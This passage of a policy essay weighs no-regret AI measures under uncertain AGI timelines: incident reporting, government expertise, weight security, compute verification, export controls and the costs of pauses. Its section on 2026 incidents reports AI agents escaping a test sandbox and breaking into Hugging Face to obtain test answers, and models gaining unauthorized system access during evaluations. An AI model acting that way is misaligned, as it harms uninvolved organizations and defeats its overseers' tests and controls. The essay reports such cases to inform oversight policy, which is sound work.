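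The main drawback of whistleblower protection is that disgruntled former employees might bring weak lawsuits. Its benefit doesn't depend on AGI, and may grow if AGI takes a long time to arrive, because new kinds of AI will keep appearing and employees will often notice their dangers years before a legislature passes a ban.

### The break-ins of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous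 hacking. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfigured test environment had let the models online in the incidents Anthropic reported, while the model in the British test was deliberately given internet access.

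Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on September 9. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first search, which covered 141,000 test transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The investigation is to last an initial eight weeks, with METR given access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

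People can want this information without expecting AGI. The organizations that Claude and OpenAI's agents broke into had no part in the tests. They would want to know who attacked them and whether it could happen again, even if AI never became more capable than it was in July.

### What a reporting duty would have added

The laws as written would have added very little. IFP concludes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. Arnold and Llerena say only that the laws "arguably" would not have. The three states' shared definition of a critical safety incident has four categories, and three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

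The fourth category applies if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack meets all of these conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, though not an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law didn't cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

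A few months before the attack, Gomez, Harré and colleagues had identified the same weakness in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). They wrote eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve an international response and applied them to ten real and constructed cases. Under the criteria, five cases called for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. They also compared their criteria with existing rules and found that both SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require reporting only after harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage, which the developer may never see. The World Health Organization, by contrast, requires countries to report any case of smallpox immediately. The study is better evidence of how the laws are worded than of how often they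 fail, because the ten cases tested the new criteria and not the laws.

Even when California requires a developer to report an incident, the report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's voluntary account already contained more than that. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report any event likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, and would let agencies ask for details. In this case, officials could have asked how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar behavior before. The law could require a brief notice first and a full report later, to avoid distracting people who are still dealing with an emergency.

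California is now trying to get such details through the courts. On November 16 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents" it knows about and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the state and the company were still arguing about basic facts.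 They would have had less to dispute if a law had specified what OpenAI had to hand over.

Even a better definition would not have covered incidents that nobody had noticed. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic found its first three cases only by reviewing old transcripts, and it still missed the fourth. Because a company that doesn't look for incidents will have none to report, a reporting duty works best alongside a duty to monitor tests or an auditor who checks that the tests were monitored.

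### What the measures cost

According to the official analysis of SB 53, California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Over an eighteen-year wait for AGI, that comes to about $35 million. This is only a guide to the scale, because the estimate assumes that the department would receive the incident reports, and the final bill gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services. The analysis also lists unknown and possibly significant costs to the state's Labor Commissioner from whistleblower cases.

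There is less evidence about the burden on companies. The bill's supporters described its requirements as minimal compared with what companies already do voluntarily. Winter and Bullock write that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Both descriptions come from people who favor such rules, and the second leaves out the work of preparing the email's contents.

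OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This is some indirect evidence that OpenAI did not find the existing duties very burdensome, since it would then have been unlikely to ask for more. However, OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing incident, and a large company can also benefit from rules that its smaller competitors find harder to follow.

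If five companies each spent $10 million a year on staff and lawyers to comply, a deliberately high guess, the total with California's $2 million would be $52 million a year, or $936 million over eighteen years. The law would then pay for itself if it prevented one $1 billion catastrophe in that time, without counting any benefit from being better prepared for AGI. If each company spent only $1 million a year, the law would need to prevent one such catastrophe in about 140 years.

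The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that accidents are prevented. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to know whether published safety plans make accidents less likely. The incidents of 2026 provide better evidence that disclosure spreads useful warnings. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement and encouraged other companies to check their own records.

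### Ritual, trade secrets and conflicting state laws

If AGI takes twenty years, disclosure could become a formality. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of incidents every year from 2027, and the state's official list of agency reports shows no end date for the requirement and already includes a due date in 2038. By then companies may be copying last year's framework and officials may be filing it unread. SB 53 is particularly vulnerable to this because companies write their own frameworks and can be fined for breaking them, so a cautious lawyer would advise them to promise as little as possible.

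Regular revision would help. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's new office will be able to write rules itself, which should make it easier to drop questions that have stopped producing useful answers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies. This suggests that a legislature in the 2030s should cut or rewrite a reporting requirement if several years of reports have not changed any decision.

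Reports are also less likely to become a formality if they concern harms that are already happening. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would count as a critical safety incident. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms as banks treat fraud, by agreeing on a normal level and raising an alarm when losses exceed it. This would give regulators something to do during a long wait for AGI, but it would cost more and require companies to agree on what to count.

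Trade secrets are a more immediate worry for companies, so California exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests. But secrecy can keep information from people who need it. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even though the federal government would usually be the one to act on a threat to national security. Winter and Bullock doubt that most states can store and use detailed reports securely, and would rather have a federal agency collect them.

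IFP would require companies to disclose how they manage risks, but would let them choose whether to publish measurements of how fast AI is automating their research. That limit seems sensible, since the measurements are closer to commercial secrets. But secrecy is a weaker objection if AGI is a long way off. Most technical secrets lose their value as competitors catch up, so a law could require companies to publish some details after a few years.

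The state laws do not yet differ much. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both New York's deadline and California's ordinary one, and both states define an incident the same way. California can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, and Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can do so too. But the differences could grow over twenty years as each legislature amends its law. Congress could prevent this with a national standard such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether they involved internal use.

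### Which measures are no-regret

Whistleblower protection is the strongest candidate for a no-regret measure. It imposes almost no burden in years when no one has a danger to report, and it covers dangers that no one foresaw when the law was written. Publishing safety frameworks and model reports also qualifies, as long as the documents stay close to what companies would write anyway. Incident reporting qualifies if it covers break-ins and near misses and the first notice is short. Under the present definition of an incident, reporting adds little burden but is not very useful, since most of the incidents it covers would be too large to hide.

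Confidential reports to the agency on how a company uses its AI models internally are low-regret because they cost little. They are most valuable if the company's private models become much more capable than its public ones, and they are wasted if nobody at the agency can understand them.

Annual audits are also low-regret, though less certainly than the other four policies. Winter and Bullock accept that audits burden companies more than publication does, but they consider the burden of a well-designed audit fairly small and note that some leading companies have asked for such a requirement. METR's investigation of four incidents at one company was due to take at least eight weeks. If audits raised each company's costs in the earlier calculation from $10 million to $30 million a year, the total would be $152 million, and the whole package would have to prevent a $1 billion catastrophe about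 every six and a half years to pay for itself. That may be worthwhile when AI is improving as fast as it is now, but less so in a decade of slow progress. A legislature could reduce the cost by requiring a full audit every few years and an extra one after any serious incident. Auditors would still get regular practice, and they could check whether the company was looking for incidents at all, which is the hardest thing to tell from incident reports.

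## Government expertise, security, verification and resilience

Safety plans and incident reports are useful only if somebody in government can understand them, and that expertise takes years to build. So do secure data centers, methods for checking what a rival's data centers are doing, and defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics. A government that started on all of these in 2027 would have made little progress a year later. It could make a great deal by 2040, but only if it kept funding the work, because specialists leave, equipment ages and attackers improve.

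### Expertise inside the government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, evaluates AI models for the US government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184.

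That budget comes from Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis's costing of CAISI's tasks, which IFP published in 2026. The costing allocates $24.6 million to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to monitoring AI and running the tests, $10.2 million to sharing the findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to recruiting experts in frontier AI. Computing power, contractors and other staff bring the total to as much as $84 million, which IFP now treats as a minimum.

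Congress is moving more slowly. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously on June 25 for a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, Congress is still negotiating that year's budget, and the stopgap law that funds the government expires on December 11.

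Over an eighteen-year wait for AGI, $84 million a year comes to about $1.5 billion. The government would benefit every year of the wait, since CAISI would also test how much AI models could help hackers or bioterrorists and advise the agencies that deal with those threats. But expertise goes out of date. Ten years ago nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so someone who leaves an AI company for the government in 2027 may know little about the systems of 2037. IFP wants CAISI to place some of its staff inside the leading companies. That would keep their knowledge current, though after several years they might become reluctant to criticize those companies.

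Politics can destroy expertise faster than technical change does. When the Trump administration proposed cutting a further $707 million from the budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asks Congress to increase CAISI's funding and guard its mission against political turnover, so protecting CAISI has some conservative support. Establishing CAISI in law would help, but the House bill authorizes money only through 2032, and Congress would still have to vote on the amount every year. If AGI is a long way off, $40 million a year that CAISI could rely on might be worth more than $84 million for three years followed by neglect.

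### Protecting model weights

RAND grades the security of AI systems from level 1 to level 5. A data center at level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and one at level 5 should withstand their highest-priority operations. According to IFP, no commercial AI data center is close to level 5, and well-resourced state hackers can already steal weights from AI companies.

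IFP wants the government to write security guidelines for the industry and test them in its own facility. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a larger version $277–345 million. Work could begin now, because the design uses existing computer hardware and needs no research breakthroughs. RAND has high confidence that such a facility could keep model weights secret for five years. If the government replaced the larger version every five years, it would build four during an eighteen-year wait, at a total cost of $1.1–1.4 billion in today's prices.

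The facility would be useful even without AGI. Officials could use models there to find and patch flaws in critical software, and could test dangerous models with less risk of an escape like OpenAI's in July. A company that unexpectedly trained a model able to do AI research by itself could also move the weights there, which it can't do today, instead of trying to rebuild its own security in a few weeks.

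Extreme security at every leading company is harder to justify if AGI is many years away, because the secrets it protects lose their value. IFP estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about eight months, so a thief who stole the best American weights would gain roughly eight months, and those weights would be unremarkable a year or two later. Ten years of strict security before AGI would mostly protect each year's models in turn, and would do little for the weights that matter most beyond giving the companies practice. This favors writing the guidelines and building the facility early, and leaving the most burdensome measures until AI is close to automating AI research, which on the shortest forecasts is already the case.

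### Checking what data centers compute

If two companies or countries agreed to limit dangerous AI research, each would want evidence that the other was keeping its word. Verification technology could provide it without exposing either side's secrets. IFP describes four approaches:

- Meters attached to a data center record signals such as its power use, which differs between training a model and running one.
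- Secure components inside AI chips report what code the chips are running.
- Spot checks rerun a small sample of the other side's computations to see whether they match what it declared.
- An AI inspector examines confidential records, answers only whether the other side has broken the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

Spot checks can work with a small sample because a cheat usually has to cheat many times. If the other side disguises 300 forbidden jobs among its declared ones and inspectors rerun a random 1% of all declared jobs, the chance that they miss every forbidden job is 0.99^300, or about 5%. These checks don't cover undeclared jobs in a data center that nobody knows about, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to track large stocks of chips.

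All of these methods are immature. Even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people work on them. Hardware is also a bottleneck, since an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP proposes that government, industry and philanthropists jointly pay for test equipment, prizes and a pilot data center. Prizes have worked in a related field. The ZPrize competitions paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography, a way to prove something about data without revealing the data. Average speedups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, although the technique is still too slow for the largest AI systems.

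IFP doesn't estimate how long the work would take. The precedent it cites is Project Vela, in which a Pentagon research agency developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Vela began in 1959, four years before the treaty it helped to verify. Four years would be too long if AGI arrived in 2028, but not if it arrived in 2036.

Of the measures in this section, verification would do the least good in a world without AGI. AI companies could use it to prove to one another that they had kept dangerous virology out of their training data, but it has few other uses. It would also become outdated quickly, because engineers would have to adapt it to new chips and cheaters would learn to make training look like ordinary use. IFP writes that the efficiency of training may be increasing at least tenfold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years,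 a number much easier to hide. A few hundred trained specialists and some working prototypes would be a cheap hedge whenever AGI arrives, but a large network of verifiable data centers built in 2028 might be obsolete before anyone signed an agreement that needed it.

### The argument for resilience over restriction

The best-known argument for putting defenses ahead of controls on AI comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, begins with a dilemma. Letting only a few closely watched organizations have powerful AI may be safest if superintelligence is coming, but if AI is a normal technology, that concentration is itself a danger, and people need wide access to AI to defend themselves.

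Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments can resolve this by estimating the probability of catastrophe and weighing costs against benefits, because there are no similar past events or precise models to support an estimate. This objection applies to the expected values in the earlier invented example, but not to its regrets, which don't depend on how likely each date is. They want governments to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

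They think resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, meets this standard best. Their no-regret measures include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, funding research on AI risks and setting up early-warning systems. They treat open releases of AI models separately, because such releases would spread defensive tools if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They think governments should encourage these releases cautiously and be ready to change course.

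They reject nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing, bans on open models and export controls. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh enforcement to get the same result. Restrictions also leave a country with a single line of defense, which fails if, for example, the weights of a secret model leak.

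The point about falling costs gets stronger the longer AGI takes to arrive. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A restriction can give defenders a few months' head start on each new model, which is worth having if they use it, but it can't keep a dangerous ability scarce for eighteen years.

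Cybersecurity fits their argument well. When automated tools for finding software flaws appeared, both attackers and defenders adopted them, and defenders had better access to the systems being tested. IFP proposes a three-year national effort to use AI to find and patch flaws in open-source software. It also wants to translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical code before 2030 into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of errors. Much of this benefit would last, although programmers would keep writing new code with new flaws. Speed is the problem, because IFP estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months, so it would double about seven times during a three-year program.

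The argument is weaker for biology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect existing defenses against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, to work against AI-assisted attacks too. IFP also wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, but it thinks attackers have a large advantage. Attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment, which take longer to build. Extra years are therefore especially valuable to defenders if they start early.

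IFP suggests spending $80 million a year on a system that looks for new pathogens in samples from travelers, wastewater and clinics. Over eighteen years that is $1.44 billion. In a pandemic that did $1 trillion of damage, the system would pay for itself by preventing less than 0.15% of it. This holds even if the pandemic is natural, which matters because the evidence that AI helps novices make biological weapons is still disputed. IFP also recommends stockpiling respirators and drugs and keeping factories ready to produce more. Drugs expire and idle factories lose their trained workers, so most of these costs recur, and they are easy to cut after a few quiet years.

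Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have done so little of this because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order, and the burden of restrictions falls on the companies that create the risk. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into restrictions that are more onerous and less effective.

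Resilience might also be insufficient if AI became much more capable than the people defending against it, although patched software and full stockpiles would still be useful. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that people could control advanced AI without aligning it, meaning without getting it to share human goals.

### What both camps accept

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three of the *AI 2027* writers, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* supports the following policies:

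- Fund research on aligning AI, and develop controls that would work even if alignment failed.
- Don't give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decision-making.
- Require developers to disclose their safety measures, have independent auditors examine their models regularly, and protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
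- Build up government expertise in tracking and evaluating AI.
- Help useful AI spread through the economy, including to people defending against cyberattacks.
- Watch for rapid AI progress that a company is keeping secret, and get information about capabilities and safety incidents to the public quickly.

None of these policies limits who may build powerful AI. The statement doesn't mention pauses, export controls or the verification of data centers, which would be more likely to divide the two camps. It also doesn't specify how strict an audit should be or who would pay for it, so the agreement might not hold once lawmakers draft an actual law.

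When they wrote it, all five expected that "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything people can do but faster and cheaper, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* writers only barely agreed, with median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Their forecasts have since moved much earlier. The group chose the shared policies because they make sense on any timeline, so this change doesn't weaken the case for them, but the *AI 2027* writers consider the policies less adequate as a result.

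### Chip export controls

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes tighter chip export controls, but Ord warns that these may have backfired by 2035. The two sides describe different effects, and both effects could be real.

IFP's case rests on computing power, which governments can restrict more easily than algorithms or data. IFP credits the controls on chipmaking machines with a 50- to 100-fold American advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but the advantage in computing power that companies can use is only about tenfold. China also gets American chips through approved sales and smuggling, rents them from cloud services abroad, and may obtain others from foreign factories through front companies. The two ratios imply that China makes very roughly a tenth to a fifth of the AI computing power it uses.

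IFP estimates that the tenfold advantage keeps American models about eight months ahead. Tighter controls could raise the advantage above a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Combining them with measures to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models could, in the best case, extend the lead beyond two years. American companies could then spend some of that time on safety without falling behind.

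The controls explain only part of the present gap. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the shortage of computing power at Chinese AI labs to both the controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The gap also depends heavily on which chips the United States sells to China, and how many. In an analysis that IFP publicized in January, the American advantage for 2026 was more than tenfold with no exports of advanced chips, but fell to a single-digit multiple or vanished if the United States sold China large numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips.

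Ord's mechanism is slower. Export controls make foreign chips scarce and unreliable, so Chinese companies buy Chinese ones. Those orders pay for new factories, and Chinese engineers improve with each generation of chips. According to Ord's Forethought essay, the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was thinking about shorter timelines. Ord adds that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan, the West's biggest source of chips. A large Chinese chip industry would then matter even more.

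Controls on chips increase demand for Chinese chips, but controls on chipmaking machines make that demand harder to meet. IFP says even China's limited output has depended on American and allied equipment. It supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would cut off all of China from immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuits onto silicon. The extra demand will produce few extra chips unless Chinese companies can replace these machines, in which case the controls will have helped to create a Chinese equipment industry as well.

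IFP's figures suggest that the controls had not backfired by August 2026, but IFP wants tighter controls, and an independent count of Chinese chips would be more convincing. The figures don't show how fast the gap is changing. To catch up by 2035, China would have to multiply its output each year by a factor 1.5 to 1.7 times the American one. If American output doubled in a year, for example, Chinese output would have to more than triple. If China took eighteen years to catch up, its yearly factor would only have to be 1.24 to 1.29 times the American one, which looks much more achievable.

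The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the chip controls along with its other work. The controls also lose chipmakers Chinese customers. This costs them little while AI chips are scarce and other buyers are waiting, but it could cost them much more if AGI takes a long time to arrive and chip supply catches up with demand.

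The case for the controls depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose they do some good if AGI arrives before China catches up, and some harm if it arrives afterwards. If China catches up in 2035, Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast gives at least a 63% chance that AGI comes first, so the controls are worth having unless the harm is more than about 1.7 times the benefit. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, so on that forecast the controls are worth having only if the benefit is larger than the harm.

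The harm includes only the growth in China's chip industry that the controls cause. China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the controls, and might have built much of the industry anyway. A government also cannot safely try one policy and then switch, because lifting the controls would not remove the factories China had built in response, and imposing them later would not recover the chips already sold.

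An annual count of the AI chips China makes, including how many it makes with its own machines, would do the most to settle the question. If the gap stays near fiftyfold and the machines are still foreign, the controls are still gaining time. If the gap halves every eighteen months, it will close around 2035 or 2036. It would also help to know whether American companies use any of their lead to work on safety, since an eight-month lead used only to build the next model faster would not make AGI safer. Until there is better evidence, the controls are a hedge against early AGI, and they are "low-regret" only for people who expect AGI before about the mid-2030s.

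## What pauses and slowdown mandates cost if transformative AI is far off

Unlike export controls, a pause would stop American companies from building the most capable AI they can. The invented example assumed that a standing pause lost a flat 100 units of value every year, which made it by far the worst choice if AGI took eighteen years. In practice, some of the losses from a pause grow much faster than its length, and several depend less on when AGI arrives than on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

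### Pausing, capping and preparing to pause

A pause can start now or wait for a trigger, as in the invented example. A long-run cap forbids systems above a ceiling but lets companies keep improving AI until they reach it. Preparing to pause means building the legal powers and monitoring that a pause would need, without ordering one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction, distinguishes preparing to stop AI development from actually stopping it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its governance team, calls the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping development on demand an "Off Switch". A "Halt" is a global moratorium that lasts until researchers have good reason to think progress can resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. The team wants both, but argues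 that even people who see no need for a Halt should want humanity to be able to impose one.

It also matters who pauses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that if the leading company pauses alone, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, including longer than it should. A strictly enforced international ban is the most likely of the three to become permanent by accident, because development could not continue anywhere.

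### How each cost grows

The most obvious loss from a pause is the good that better AI would have done. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points to illustrate how much AI might add to annual economic growth. If a pause eliminated the entire 1.8-point gain, people would forgo extra income equal to 1.8% of their actual income after one year, 15% after eight years and 38% after eighteen. Over eighteen years, the losses would add up to about 3.4 years of income, roughly 190 times the loss from a one-year pause. This is a high estimate, because businesses would still be adopting existing AI models. But they would eventually run out of new uses for those models, so the total loss grows faster than the length of the pause.

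Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. The loss from a pause depends on how long it delays AGI and whether AGI would have gone well, so delaying a successful AGI by one year loses about the same whether it would have come in 2028 or 2045. But the loss of smaller medical advances that people would have made with ordinary AI tools does add up over a long wait.

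Development could also move elsewhere, and the longer a pause lasts, the less computing power a secret project needs to catch up. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading companies stopped, a project with a tenth of their computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half.

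At the same rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need less than one chip after eighteen years. At the slow end of the estimate, one halving every 14 months, it would need two or three. The trend is unlikely to continue that long, and Carlsmith expects a pause to slow it, because researchers need a lot of computing power for experiments. Still, inspectors who began with a few enormous data centers would have to watch smaller and smaller ones. Carlsmith thinks that reliably detecting secret research on algorithms would take much more frightening surveillance than monitoring large data centers would.

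For these reasons Carlsmith thinks an international pause could work for a few years, perhaps somewhat longer, but probably not for decades. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to pause now but expects AGI in the 2040s. If a pause can hold for only about five years, one that starts in 2027 will collapse around 2032, long before it is most needed.

Chips and better algorithms can also accumulate while training is paused, so that AI jumps ahead when the pause ends. This potential is called an overhang. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year, while the amount needed for a given result halves every eight months. After a one-year pause, companies could train with the equivalent of nearly six times as much computing power as before. After a five-year pause, they could train with the equivalent of about 5,800 times as much, and people would have had no chance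 to get used to the systems that would otherwise have been built in between.

A real overhang would probably be smaller, since companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them. Governments could also lift the limits in steps. But if companies catch up quickly, the pause will have delayed AGI by less than its own length, which reduces both the forgone benefits and the extra time for safety research.

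A pause would also keep researchers from gaining experience with new systems. OpenAI found out that its agents might attack another company, as they did Hugging Face, only because it had built agents capable of doing so. Researchers would miss little during a short pause, because they still have plenty to learn about existing models. After ten years they would have much less left to learn, and if the AGI of 2045 works differently from the models of 2027, some of what they had learned might not apply.

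The last drawback is political. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help. On a long timeline, a government would have to defend the pause through many years without visible danger while the forgone income kept growing. Supporters could say that the pause had prevented harm, but would have trouble proving it.

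### The gain-of-function pause of 2014

The US government has already tried an open-ended pause on a dangerous kind of research. In October 2014 it stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals, and asked scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause was supposed to last until the government adopted a new policy, after reviews by a biosecurity advisory board and the National Academies. The government didn't set an end date or specify how safe the research had to become.

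The advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in December 2017, more than three years after it began. By then the agency had exempted about half of the 21 projects it first halted. Funding resumed because officials had finished writing a procedure for reviewing proposals, not because anyone had shown that the experiments were safe. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

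This is mild evidence against the fear that temporary pauses become permanent, but the pause affected only a few government-funded projects. An equally vague pause on AI would hold up a large private industry, whose companies would have strong reasons to argue that they had already met whatever condition the government had in mind. Before the pause started, the government would need to decide what evidence would let training resume and who would judge it.

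### Growth, longer lives and the risk of extinction

Several economists have tried to calculate how much danger the benefits of AI would justify. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Call the extra growth *g*, the yearly risk *δ*, and the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, *v*. It is worth using the AI for another year as long as

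*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

In the United States *v* is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. With a yearly risk of 2%, the left side is 12%, which exceeds 10%, so society should stop immediately. With a risk of 1%, society should continue until *v*, which rises as people get richer, reaches 10.

How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would make people's consumption 55 times as high but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Jones made up the risk figures to show how sensitive the answer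 is to the assumptions.

The same rule gives a rough test for a pause during a long wait. If AI adds 0.6 percentage points to growth and *v* is 6, stopping makes sense only if continued development carries an extinction risk of more than 0.1% a year. If AI adds 1.8 points, the threshold is 0.3%. Someone who thinks AGI is twenty years away and that nothing built before then could kill everyone would probably put the risk below both figures. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over those twenty years is 0.5% a year, which favors a pause if the pause would remove the risk and not just postpone it.

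Jones also considers a one-time extinction risk from adopting advanced AI. With a coefficient of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption would raise this only to 7.1%, because people gain less from additional consumption as they get richer. If the AI also halves the death rate, however, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because the lower risk of dying from other causes can offset the risk of extinction. The case against a pause is therefore much stronger if AI would lead to large medical advances than if it would only make people richer.

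Jones's model doesn't include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) adds this option, along with economic growth that doesn't come from AI, and both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Houlden later found a mistake in the code that calculates the best length of pause, and the corrected version includes cases in which some pause is better than none.

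A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In the earlier calculation, the income lost to a pause passes 5% in the third year if AI would have added 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, and in the ninth if it would have added 0.6. A long pause would therefore be an expensive way to remove a 1% risk, but it could still be reasonable if it removed a 20% risk.

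### What society learns by waiting

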